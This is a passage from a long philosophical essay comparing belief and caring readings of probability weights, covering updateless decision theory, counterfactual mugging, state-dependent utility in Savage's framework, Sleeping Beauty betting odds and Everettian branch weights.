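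Redescribing updating as indifference extends the caring reading to people who have never heard of UDT. An ordinary Bayesian who refuses Omega may have changed her beliefs or narrowed her concern, and in these cases her choices fit both descriptions. But on the belief reading she ignores the heads world because it isn't real, whereas the factor e(w, π) depends on whether she is in a world. That factor would lead her to ignore even a real world that lacked her.

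### What the indifferent agent would have to want

Fallenstein doubts that anyone has such preferences. An agent with them wouldn't care at all about a version of itself that was identical until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't hand it a button. If you do have them, Fallenstein says, you should press, and the updateless rule gives the same answer because the indifference is then part of your utility function. Someone who wants humanity to survive whether or not she is there to see it has no reason to adopt the indifference just to make her choices match a Bayesian's.

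The pseudo-Bayesian rule also makes choices depend on where zero utility is set. Utilities normally have no fixed zero, just as temperatures can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so adding 10 to every outcome leaves all choices the same. But the pseudo-Bayesian rule always values worlds without you at zero. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button. The world is worth 5 with you in it and 8 without you. An updateless agent refuses to press, because 8 is more than 5. The pseudo-Bayesian agent compares 5 with 0 and presses. Now subtract 10 from everything, making the values −5 and −2. The updateless agent still refuses, but the pseudo-Bayesian agent compares −5 with 0 and now refuses too, though nothing about the situation has changed.

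So redescribing updating as indifference requires a number for how good it is for you not to exist, which ordinary updating doesn't use. Fallenstein finds such a number in intuitions about what is valuable, but not in intuitions about evidence. The naive rule does no better in this example, because someone who refuses exists in no world and the rule has to divide by zero.

Fallenstein also mentions a patch that discards a world only if you would be absent from it under every policy. In the button case, each of the four worlds contains a button-holder under one policy or the other, so the patched rule discards nothing and correctly leads you to refuse. But the patch depends on which acts you count as possible, and adding an option could restore a discarded world. Fallenstein rejects it as ad hoc.

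A reader of *SUDT* had defended a milder form of the indifference. He supposed that the decider cares whether humanity's future is good or bad in their own world, but not in other worlds. Such a decider refuses the mugger even when following the updateless rule. The reader suggested that the theory might need to ban selfish utilities to solve the puzzle. Fallenstein answered that it isn't a decision theory's job to say what people should value. Fallenstein had also tried imagining being a mind that doesn't exist but can still influence the real world, and reported, "I definitely don't completely stop caring."

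### Possible minds that nobody runs

Fallenstein calls such a mind an "l-zombie", short for logical philosophical zombie. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't, like a program that would compute the person's thoughts but is never run. The usual philosophical zombie, by contrast, has a body and behaviour like ours but no experiences. Fallenstein suspects there are no l-zombies, because an infinite universe, or any of several kinds of multiverse, would contain every possible human brain somewhere. But nobody can be certain of that, and the idea is useful for testing arguments that start from "I exist".

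If somebody ran an l-zombie's program, it would insist that it had experiences and so couldn't be an l-zombie. Your own insistence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In a universe of modest size, the great majority of possible minds never run, so if you refuse to update on your experiences, you must conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie. Fallenstein couldn't accept this, and proposed letting everyone reason "I think, therefore I am". L-zombies who reason this way are wrong, but nobody experiences their mistakes, and everyone who actually has the thought is right. What l-zombies would do next seldom matters, because their programs never run.

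Your choice after one coin result can affect what happens after the other if somebody predicts it. In Fallenstein's version of the counterfactual mugging, a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads. Omega now lets you choose between an AI that will be good for humanity and the destruction of humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted you would choose on heads. Under the prior, a policy of choosing the AI saves humanity with probability 0.001, and a policy of choosing destruction saves it with probability 0.999.

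Suppose also that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on tails. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody had a motive to commit to choosing destruction. In 2010 Fallenstein argued that you therefore shouldn't choose it, but the idea of l-zombies later changed Fallenstein's mind. If the sky had been green, the blue-sky version of you would have been an l-zombie, and Omega would have predicted its answer and acted on it. If the l-zombie reasons "I exist, so the coin landed heads, so I should take the AI", the real people under the green sky die.

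Some readers objected that Omega can't predict what a mind would say without in effect running it, in which case the mind exists after all. Others replied that prediction often requires much less, since one can guess how a writer would answer a new question from his earlier writing.

Fallenstein would choose destruction in this case and grieve over it. A person who actually hears Omega say "heads" is in the world where humanity is about to die, and she should believe that. The prior weight of 0.999 that guides the choice is not her degree of belief that humanity will survive. This choice is hard to explain if the prior is read as belief, just as the $100 on tails was.

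### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) takes the opposite side. He accepts evidential decision theory (EDT) and also thinks agents should update on who and where they find themselves to be. One rule he considers defensible shifts weight towards a world in proportion to how many of its observers see what you see.

Critics of this combination point to a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer a woman called Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Then they put her to sleep and wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if tails. She can't tell the wakings apart. At each waking they offer her a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

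The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes, her rule gives tails a probability of 2/3. She knows that on tails she will decide the same way both times, so she values the new bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails ($12 − $14).

DiGiovanni replies that Beauty can avoid the loss if she can commit on Sunday. She has nothing to update on then, so she sees the problem and commits to taking only the first bet. If she can't commit then, she thinks on waking that tails is more likely, and he sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday. Similarly, he thinks you should commit to paying in the mugging if you can, but refuse if you are "born into" the problem, because the world where the coin landed otherwise "simply doesn't exist".

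He also thinks it odd to choose one's beliefs by looking at one's bets. Beauty's loss depends on her using evidential reasoning and caring about her other waking self's winnings. If she gave up updating to avoid the loss, she would have to start updating again when she became more selfish or changed her mind about decision theory. He can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way. On the caring reading, the weights are values, so it is no surprise if they vary with how selfish she is. The argument therefore has force only for someone who already thinks the weights are beliefs.

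Refusing to update can also lose you money, as another of his examples shows. You and nine other people enter a room, and God picks one of you at random and tosses a coin. On heads only the chosen person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If you get a red jacket, don't update on this, and care only about your own money, the deal looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 25 cents. Someone who updates gives heads a probability of 1/11 and declines. An updateless agent that compares whole policies also declines, so the example is an objection only to people who stop updating but still choose one act at a time.

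DiGiovanni deals with cases like the button only in a footnote, because he sees no new kind of difficulty in them. He compares them with XOR blackmail, a puzzle in which a perfect predictor sends you a letter demanding money only if your house is sound and you will pay, or if it has termites and you won't. He points out that once you have the letter, you can't refuse and then find that the house is sound. The button case has the same structure, so if Omega never errs, nobody who holds the button and refuses will find that humanity flourished.

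That is true, which is why pressing looks attractive to someone who already has the button. But a population of pressers is no more likely to have a flourishing humanity than a population of refusers, and half of the pressers are a dollar poorer. DiGiovanni agrees that pressing is counterintuitive, and his theory lets an agent commit in advance not to press. The remaining dispute is about agents who never had the chance to commit.

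### Where selfish values fit

Dai also has doubts about the updateless side, and wrote in the discussion under *SUDT* that he wasn't sure UDT gets counterfactual mugging right, because the theory is incompatible with selfishness. If you copy a selfish human, each copy favours itself, whereas copies of an updateless agent both care about copy 1 to the same extent, relative to copy 2. An updateless agent may favour one particular copy, as long as it always does, but it can't have a preference for "me" that refers to a different copy depending on which one holds it.

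*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs for a selfish agent. One is the agent whose concern narrows with each observation. Another values only its own perceptions, and it too refuses to pay Omega. The third has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. This design is stable, but Dai didn't think it could apply to humans, who aren't born with such a description. A reader suggested that a brain could point to its owner without describing him, much as the same memory address holds different data on different computers. This explains how selfishness could work without a description, but it also brings back the instability, because a copied brain would point to the copy.

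Dai told DiGiovanni in 2024 that if agents tend to rewrite themselves as updateless and give up preferences about "me", most agents in the universe may descend from ones that did so. Dai found it strange that updating should be correct if almost nobody does it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, and that no predecessor had bound him. He said he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has problems of its own.

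Taken literally, that last remark describes a preference close to the one Fallenstein thought nobody has. But DiGiovanni holds the belief reading, and doesn't mean the remark as an account of his probabilities. He says that when he forms beliefs, he doesn't seem to be answering a question about how much he cares about different worlds.

DiGiovanni does accept that an agent should make itself updateless when it can, using the prior it has at that moment. Dai asked why it should use that prior. Suppose you resolve today that if philosophy ever convinces you to stop updating, you will go back to the weights you hold now. When that day comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the issue, and that only an accident prevented you. You could then go back to the weights you had at fifteen instead. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct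 a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor, which he doesn't occupy. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have the power to set their outlook for life.

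## A bet on a biased coin: whether choices can tell belief from care

DiGiovanni can say what forming a belief seems like to him, but someone who saw only his choices could not check his account. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who holds the caring reading, illustrates the problem in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* with a coin that lands heads with probability 90%. On his reading, this means that he cares nine times as much about futures where the coin lands heads as about futures where it lands tails. He would therefore rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, though he adds that this doesn't mean he wants it to land heads.

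### Two descriptions of the same bets

Suppose each extra dollar is worth the same as the last. On the belief reading, heads has a weight of 0.9 and tails 0.1, and a dollar is worth the same in either case. An equivalent description gives each a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the value of everything that happens on heads by 1.8 and on tails by 0.2.

| Bet | Weights 0.9 and 0.1, equal values | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, values × 1.8 and × 0.2 |
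|---|---|---|
| Win $1 on heads, lose $5 on tails | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Win $1 on heads, lose $9 on tails | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 9 = 0 |
| Win $1 on heads, lose $12 on tails | 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 | 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 12 = −0.3 |

The columns agree for every possible bet, because 0.5 × 1.8 is 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1. The same trick works with any number of worlds. Take any other set of weights Q that gives a positive weight to every world with a positive weight in P. Then

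Σ P(w) × U(w, a) = Σ Q(w) × [P(w) ÷ Q(w)] × U(w, a), summed over all worlds w,

and the number in square brackets is the multiplier for each world. One could even give heads a weight of 0.1 and tails 0.9, with multipliers of 9 and 1/9, and still accept and refuse exactly the same bets.

We can't infer a wish for heads from bets either. If Garrabrant wanted the coin to land heads, and heads was worth an extra 100 to him whatever he had staked, the expected value of every option would rise by 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the ranking of the options would stay the same.

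Garrabrant treats uncertainty about which world one is in as a matter of values, but uncertainty about mathematics keeps its ordinary probabilities, at least for now. He said this in reply to a reader who asked whether he cares about worlds in which the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 about as much as worlds in which it is 7. If he offered nine to one both on the coin and against the digit being a 7, nobody could tell from the odds alone that the first bet expressed how much he cares about different worlds and the second expressed a belief.

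### The husband and the operation

Economists and statisticians met this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seemed to justify the method. It showed that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they can be described as maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But those probabilities are unique only if a prize has the same value in every state, meaning every way the world might turn out. When a prize's value varies from one state to another, decision theorists call its utility state-dependent.

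Robert Aumann pressed this point on Savage in 1971, in a letter later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Jean Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) considers four ways such a man, Mr Smith, might react to her death. Suppose Smith is a surgeon who thinks his wife has a 1/2 chance of surviving, and that he will enjoy everything half as much if she dies. A dollar if she lives is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets exactly like a man who puts her chance of survival at 2/3 and would enjoy the money equally either way. Savage's method therefore gives his belief as 2/3 when it is actually 1/2.

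If his wife's death would leave Smith so devastated that money meant nothing to him, he would give up any sum payable on her death for a cent payable on her survival. Savage's method then gives her death a probability of zero, though Smith thinks it as likely as not. Baccelli calls an event cognitively null if a person ignores it because she thinks it can't happen, and conatively null if she ignores it because nothing that happens in it matters to her. Someone who has seen tails and won't pay Omega could be ignoring the heads world for either reason. Fallenstein's redescription of updating as indifference depends on the choice being the same in both cases.

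Some changes in value do show up in choices. Suppose the death would make Smith more cautious, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but only the square root of x if she dies. He can bet on her death, which has probability 0.5, or on an event with probability 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he prefers the bet on the event, which scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 against 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers the bet on her death, which scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. No fixed pair of probabilities with a single scale of value explains this switch, so an observer could infer that the way he values money depends on the outcome. A care weight, however, multiplies all the value in a world by one number, so an observer could not detect it from his bets, just as they could not detect the downhearted husband's grief.

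Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes should be described more fully, as "$50 and she has survived" or "$50 and she has died", each of which has a fixed value. Baccelli objects that the theorem would then require people to rank impossible options, such as one that gives them "$50 and she has survived" even if she dies.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane sharpened the problem in 1990 with an example about currencies. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain event happens and two dollars if it doesn't, and a woman is indifferent between receiving $100 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. If we measure her bets in dollars, she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But the same bets pay €100 if the event happens and €50 if it doesn't, so if we measure them in euros, the probability is 1/3. To pick a probability, we must first decide which currency has the same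 value to her in both states, and we can't determine that from her choices.

Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls it a tacit convention that a prize has the same value in every state. Savage's conditions don't imply this, so the probabilities we infer from a person's choices may not represent her beliefs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) adds that nobody could refute the convention by observing choices.

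### Ways of getting beliefs back

One remedy, which Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed in 1981, is to ask Smith to rank imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, in addition to observing his own bets. He might say that he would rather have an even chance of "$50 and she has survived" than of "$50 and she has died", and by how much. These answers depend only on his values, since the lottery supplies the odds. If they show that a dollar is worth twice as much to him when she lives, we can divide his 0.5 for a dollar on survival by 2. The result is 0.25, the same as his figure for a dollar on death, so he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities* (Karni 2003) develops this method and requires the imaginary preferences to be consistent with the real ones.

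The drawback is that nobody can act on these rankings. Smith can choose between two bets given his opinion about the operation, but he can't choose which opinion to have. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

The method also seems unlikely to help with Garrabrant's coin. If he were asked to imagine that heads and tails are equally likely, he would presumably take this to mean caring equally about both, and would then value a dollar equally on each. Dividing by equal values leaves 0.9 and 0.1. Calling these numbers beliefs assumes that he imagined equal probabilities rather than equal caring.

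Another remedy requires the person to have some influence over the event. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target may miss it on purpose, which makes his bets a poor guide to what he thinks of his aim. But influence also limits how far we can redescribe someone's choices. Suppose a woman can raise the chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 at no cost. To redescribe her, we need a multiplier h for heads and another, t, for tails, which stay the same whatever she does. The new probabilities are the old ones divided by the multipliers, and they must add up to one in both cases:

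0.5 ÷ h + 0.5 ÷ t = 1 and 0.9 ÷ h + 0.1 ÷ t = 1.

The only solution is h = t = 1, so only the original description fits. Baccelli (2019) proves a general version of this in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The result holds only if the value of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on which act the person chose, and he stresses that this is a further assumption.

An updateless agent cannot influence its prior in this way. Biasing a coin changes how the coin lands within some worlds, but not how much weight the agent gives those worlds.

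Baccelli also found that influence isn't always necessary, because people who don't maximise expected utility can reveal more. Consider a cautious woman who thinks the chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.9, and judges every bet by whichever figure makes it look worst. She uses 0.5 for a bet that pays on heads and 0.9 for a bet that pays on tails. Both figures affect her choices, and the two equations above apply to her as well. Baccelli therefore answers the question of whether choices can reveal beliefs with "Not at all" for someone who maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities, and "Perhaps" for others. Even for others, the figures may mix what a person believes with how much she dislikes uncertainty. The updateless agent has a single prior, so it falls under "Not at all".

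This leaves the caring reading open but doesn't support it, because if choices can't show that the weights are beliefs, they can't show that the weights are concerns either. These authors also don't doubt that Smith has a belief about the operation. The point of their example is that his wife might want his opinion as a surgeon before she decides whether to go ahead, and a chance of 1/2 could lead her to a different decision than a chance of 2/3.

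With Smith we have other evidence. We could watch how he bets on the same operation when the patient is a stranger, or look at how his earlier patients did. A reader of Garrabrant's post worried that anyone who confused probability with caring would lose at poker. Another replied that the two are very different in practice because everyday cases are causally connected, but that for whole universes that can't affect one another, we are free to choose where to draw the line. That seems right, and it limits the lesson of the biased coin. The caring reading is hardest to dismiss for whole worlds, where nobody can repeat the experiment with a stranger. For an actual coin that someone has tossed a thousand times, it is only another way to write a number we already had good reasons to accept.

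Some decision theorists have stopped trying to separate probability from utility. They keep only the product of the two in each state, which is enough to predict a good deal of economic behaviour. Baccelli rejects this approach for anyone who wants to find out what a person believes, as Smith's wife would.

### Worlds that do not simply add up

So far every agent has valued each world separately and added up the results. The two readings can lead to different choices when an agent doesn't do this. If only one world is real, only one of the outcomes in the sum will happen. If all of them are real, someone might care about features of the whole collection, such as its variety or how equally things are distributed across the worlds. Dai's formula excludes such preferences, as the case of the dying language showed.

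Suppose there are two worlds with equal weights, and in each the agent can preserve either music or poetry. Preserving music is worth 10 and preserving poetry 9. An agent who thinks both worlds are real may also want each art to survive somewhere, and value this at 3.

| Preserved in world 1 | Preserved in world 2 | Weighted sum | With 3 added for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Music | 10 | 10 |
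| Music | Poetry | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Poetry | Music | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Poetry | Poetry | 9 | 9 |

No choice of weights and separate utilities for each world can reproduce her ranking. She prefers poetry in just one world, whichever it is, to music in both. Having poetry only in world 1 differs from having music in both only in what happens in world 1, so an agent that adds weighted utilities across worlds would have to prefer poetry there. By the same argument, it would have to prefer poetry in world 2. It would then rank poetry in both worlds highest, but she ranks it lowest.

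An observer could detect this difference. If only one world is real, only one art will survive whichever mixed plan she picks, so the 3 points are hard to justify, though she might prefer a mixed plan because it gives the lovers of each art an equal chance. Even if her choices show that she treats both worlds as real, an observer couldn't tell from them whether the weight of 0.5 measures how much she cares about a world or how real it is. A reader of Garrabrant's post held the degree-of-reality view with much the same weights, and thought the only difference was that Garrabrant had moved the weights into his utility function.

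Fairness can have the same effect. Someone who cares about the gap between a rich world and a poor one has to consider the two together. Someone who only thinks help matters more to people who are badly off can still value each world separately and add up the results, because she can decide how badly off each world is without looking at the others.

In another discussion, Garrabrant conceded that he might care more about complicated universes than he would if only one universe existed, picked at random according to the same weights. He attributed this to risk aversion. His reasoning is presumably that if only one universe exists, doing well in the most likely ones protects against ending up with nothing, whereas if all of them exist there is no such gamble. He still expected to care about universes in much the same way as someone who believed that they have degrees of reality.

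Others doubt that variety across worlds should count. One contributor to the discussion felt that a million copies of one good thing were worth less than a million different good things, but suspected that this intuition came from living in a single universe and may not apply to universes that never communicate. If it doesn't, the right way to care about many worlds is to add up their value, and the caring reading again recommends the same choices as the belief reading.

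### Sleeping Beauty's chocolate

How much someone values repeated things can change their betting odds, even when nobody doubts the facts. Sleeping Beauty, the woman from the pair of losing bets, wakes once on heads and twice on tails. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, asks at what odds she should be willing to bet on heads each time she wakes.

With money the answer is 1/3. If she bets to win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails, she breaks even on average, because on tails she loses the $1 twice.

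Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate, which Sleeping Beauty eats on the spot. At each waking she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a random number generator, run afresh each time, gives a number below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she likes both options equally. If one piece is worth 1, the first option has an expected value of 0.5. The second is worth p if the coin landed heads, because she wakes once. If it landed tails, she wakes twice, and the value depends on what she thinks of eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it in between.

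If the second piece counts fully, her two chances on tails are worth 2p, and the condition is 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p = 0.5, which gives p = 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, her two chances on tails are worth only the probability of getting at least one piece, which is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The condition becomes p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi thinks that two identical forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, which puts his answer between 1/3 and 0.382.

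The coin is fair, and Beauty knows everything about the experiment except how the coin landed and whether this is her first or second waking. Yet her odds on heads depend on what she values. A reader of Garrabrant's post had earlier discussed a similar case, in which a person splits into nine copies whenever a coin lands tails. If the coin is fair, the break-even odds imply a probability of 1/10 for heads when every copy's winnings go into a common pot, and 1/2 when only one copy's bet counts. The reader drew the more general conclusion that there are no meaningful probabilities beyond the answers to such questions about how to bet.

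The example does not require so strong a conclusion. A defender of the belief reading can say that Beauty has one probability for heads, and that the chocolate odds differ from it because the bet also depends on what she thinks of repetition, just as Smith's bets also depend on his grief. One of Matolcsi's readers similarly objected that how likely something is and how one should bet on it are different ideas, even when they give the same number.

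Matolcsi's attempts to find a better bet lead back to Savage's assumption that a prize can have the same value in every state. Money fails because ten dollars would be nearly worthless after hyperinflation, so offering it can't show how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is. Chocolate fails because of repetition. So he imagines a different prize, a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. This works well for rain or hyperinflation, and it brings Beauty's odds back to 1/3. But if the question is whether we live in a simulation, he can't say whether the planet should appear inside it or outside. And if the question is how many alien civilisations exist, one more planet may matter less in a universe already full of life. For questions like these he gives up probabilities and asks only what to do, though he still uses probabilities for everyday matters.

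### Preferences about other worlds' facts

Some contributors to LessWrong call a preference nosy if it extends to worlds in which the facts behind it don't hold. Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 0.5 to the hypothesis that eating meat is wrong and 0.5 to the hypothesis that it is fine, and each hypothesis comes with a world in which the facts support it. If neither hypothesis involves nosy preferences, the preferences under each concern only how much meat people eat in its own world. An updateless agent then bans meat in the first world and allows it in the second, as an agent that learned the facts would.

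Now suppose the first hypothesis is nosy, with 0.6 of its concern on its own world and 0.4 on the world where meat is fine. In that second world, the case against meat has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the case for it has 0.5. The agent still allows meat if the stakes are equal on both sides, but it will hedge, for example by forgoing a kind of meat that gives little pleasure and that the first hypothesis condemns most. The agent has no doubt about which world it is in, but to an observer it would seem to have a remaining doubt of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%, that meat is wrong. It hedges because it is also acting for values that would be correct in the other world.

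So nosy concern looks like leftover belief. A contributor to the discussion suggested that it may also obey a similar constraint. Just as probabilities must sum to one, the more concern a hypothesis directs at other worlds, the less it can direct at its own. This limits the interference only if each hypothesis has a fixed total of concern, as in the example. Demski's rainbow hypothesis had no fixed total, so it could determine the choice in both worlds.

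Participants disagreed about whether such preferences make sense. One mocked them by imagining a person who thanks Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, then concludes that eating them would still be wrong if Zeus had said they were unfeeling. This seems absurd if Zeus would have been telling the truth. If he might have been mistaken, the conclusion is sound, but it requires only ordinary uncertainty about whether to trust him, not a nosy preference. Another participant thought some interference was perfectly reasonable. Someone who could look into a universe whose inhabitants had decided that torture is good might well hope for an accident that reversed their values.

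The sceptic about nosy preferences preferred to drop probabilities and give an agent a single utility function over what happens in all worlds at once. Such a function can represent a wish for variety, a dislike of inequality or a nosy preference, and it removes the need to distinguish belief from value. But arbitrary weights return when two agents with different utility functions, U and V, want to act as one. Any compromise that neither could improve on without a loss to the other maximises a×U + b×V for some numbers a and b, and the theory doesn't determine those numbers.

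## Branches of a quantum measurement: the caring reading in physics

So far, nothing outside the agent has settled which weights it should use. Quantum mechanics may be an exception. On one interpretation, all of a person's futures are real, and the theory assigns a number to each. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed that a rational person should use these numbers to decide how much to care about each future.

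### Everett's branches

Quantum mechanics describes the world by a state that changes smoothly and predictably. The state can combine alternatives that seem to exclude each other, such as an atom's spin pointing up and pointing down. In the textbook account, measuring the spin makes the state jump at random to one of the two. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed leaving out the jump. The combination then spreads from the atom to the measuring device and to the person reading it, and both results happen, each in its own branch of the universe. A process called decoherence stops these branches from affecting one another, so people in one branch see nothing of the others.

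The state gives each branch an amplitude, and the branch's weight is the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose an experimenter is about to measure an atom with amplitudes of about 0.58 for up and 0.82 for down. The weights are then 1/3 and 2/3. In the textbook theory, the chance of each result equals its weight. This is the Born rule, and experiments agree with it very well. On Everett's view, however, she can know in advance that one of her successors will see up and another will see down, so it is unclear what could have a chance of 1/3.

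In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves later separated a practical difficulty from an evidential one. The practical difficulty is that an experimenter who must choose between a disaster on the up branch and a disaster on the down branch seems to have no grounds for choosing, since either way one branch will have a disaster and the other won't. The evidential difficulty is that physicists believe quantum mechanics because results turn up about as often as the Born rule predicts. If every possible series of results happens in some branch, it is hard to see why the series we observed should count in the theory's favour.

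### Betting on both results

The physicist David Deutsch addressed the practical problem in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace developed his answer. They ask how a rational person would bet on a measurement if she knew she would branch, and they try to prove that she must weight the branches by the Born rule.

Wallace (2005) gives the simplest version of the argument in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he keeps online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. A universe is about to split into two branches, and a particle will decay in only one of them. An agent can take a bet that pays $1,000 if the particle decays or one that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. The device that pays out also erases every trace of what the particle did and which bet she took. Whichever bet she takes, the universe then contains one branch where she has $1,000 and one where she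 has nothing. If she cares only about what happens after the payout, she should be indifferent between the bets, so she gives the two branches equal weight. She doesn't mind whether the erasure takes place, so she should be indifferent between the bets without it too.

In quantum mechanics the two bets lead to the same overall state only if the branches have equal weights, so unequal weights need another step. The experimenter can link her atom to a second system that has three equally weighted results, so that the first result occurs if the spin is up and the second or third if it is down. By the earlier argument she must treat the three results alike, so she must give spin up 1/3 and spin down 2/3, which are the Born weights. To reach the same conclusion for an atom that she measures directly, Deutsch and Wallace need an axiom called Measurement Neutrality. Under this axiom, a rational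 agent doesn't care how a device measures something, provided that the atom's state, the quantity measured and the payoffs are the same. With a few further steps, the argument covers weights that aren't fractions.

No such proof exists for an ordinary coin. Its two sides may be perfectly symmetrical, but only one lands upwards, and anyone who knew which would bet on it regardless of the symmetry. In Everett's universe both results happen, so no such fact breaks the symmetry. Wallace regards this as a great advantage of Everett's view, though Price, in *Probability in the Everett World*, sees it as the source of the view's troubles. If the proof works, it is stronger than Savage's theorem, which allows two rational people to disagree about the chance of rain. The proof requires rational people who agree about the quantum state to bet at the same odds.

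### Caring about every successor

Decision theory was made for people who don't know what will happen. Wallace and the philosopher Simon Saunders replied that the experimenter should feel uncertain anyway, because she should expect to become one of her successors without knowing which. Greaves disagrees. She argues that a person can be uncertain about something only if she thinks there is a fact she doesn't know. Both successors have the experimenter's memories and come from her in the same way, so there is no fact about which of them she will become. The experimenter should be certain that she will see up and that she will see down, though neither successor will see both.

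Greaves therefore uses Derek Parfit's account of survival to justify applying decision theory without uncertainty. On this account, caring about your future means caring about later people who have the right mental and causal connections to you now. Usually there is only one such person at a time. After a measurement there are several, and the experimenter has the same reason to care about each of them as she would have to care about a single successor. The numbers in Deutsch's theorem then measure how much she cares about each successor.

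Greaves illustrates this with an experimenter who can sign a form. If she signs, her up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. If chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and the weights are 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, signing scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and not signing scores 0, so she should sign. On Greaves's reading, she signs because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not because she thinks the chocolate is more likely.

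Just after the measurement, before looking at the device, each successor is uncertain which branch she is in. One could argue that the experimenter should plan according to the odds the successors would accept at that moment. Greaves thinks this argument works but hides the real reason for the choice, which is what the experimenter wants for each successor, not the successors' brief uncertainty.

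Her proposal comes close to the degree-of-reality reading. She allows that there may be "less" of a low-weight successor, but insists that every successor is completely real.

### The price of giving up uncertainty

Greaves admits that her reading weakens the case for Measurement Neutrality. The device's inner workings may seem irrelevant to somebody who is uncertain about a single future, but somebody who cares about her successors might also care how many there are. Greaves considers an Egalitarian, who cares equally about each branch because each is equally real. If a direct measurement produces one branch for up and one for down, the Egalitarian weights them 1/2 each. If the measurement uses the linked system, it produces one branch for up and two for down, so she weights them 1/3 and 2/3. She therefore isn't indifferent between the two methods, and Greaves concedes that just calling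 the Egalitarian unreasonable would beg the question.

Greaves objects to the Egalitarian for a different reason, which is that branches can't be counted. Decoherence picks out branches only roughly, and their number depends on how finely one divides the state. Other rules also depend on how the state is divided. If somebody cares about branches in proportion to the squares of their weights, two branches with weight 0.5 each get equal care. But if we describe the second as two branches with weight 0.25 each, the squares are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the first branch now gets two thirds of the care, though nothing physical has changed. The Born weights avoid this problem because a branch's weight always equals the sum of its parts' weights.

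The lack of a good alternative doesn't prove the Born rule, and Greaves accepts it as something close to a basic principle. She compares it with self-interest. If someone asks why you should care about the later person who will have your memories, the best answer may be that this is what self-interest is. People who don't care about that later person are consistent but tend to die out, just as people who ignore the branch weights are consistent but tend to die out in the high-weight branches. Greaves thinks the Deutsch-Wallace proof shows that accepting the Born rule is coherent, but that anyone who rejects Measurement Neutrality need not accept the rule.

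### Why care in those proportions?

The philosopher Huw Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, accepts most of Greaves's case against uncertainty but sees a separate problem with the caring measure. Suppose a shark has bitten off his leg, and surgeons offer to grow him a new one by copying the other. There is a small risk that he will lose both legs. He can reasonably accept, because the legless man he might become will almost certainly never exist. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy and leave the copy legless. This bothers him, even when he hears that the copy will be in another branch with a very low weight. He says that pain on such a branch is still "real pain, despite its weight."

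Low probability and low weight give different reasons for neglecting someone. When we ignore an improbable victim, we are nearly certain that there will be no victim, whereas an Everettian who ignores a low-weight victim is certain that there will be one. Price is not satisfied by the suggestion that there is less of a low-weight person, since he can't see why concern for a real person's welfare should depend on how much of that person there is.

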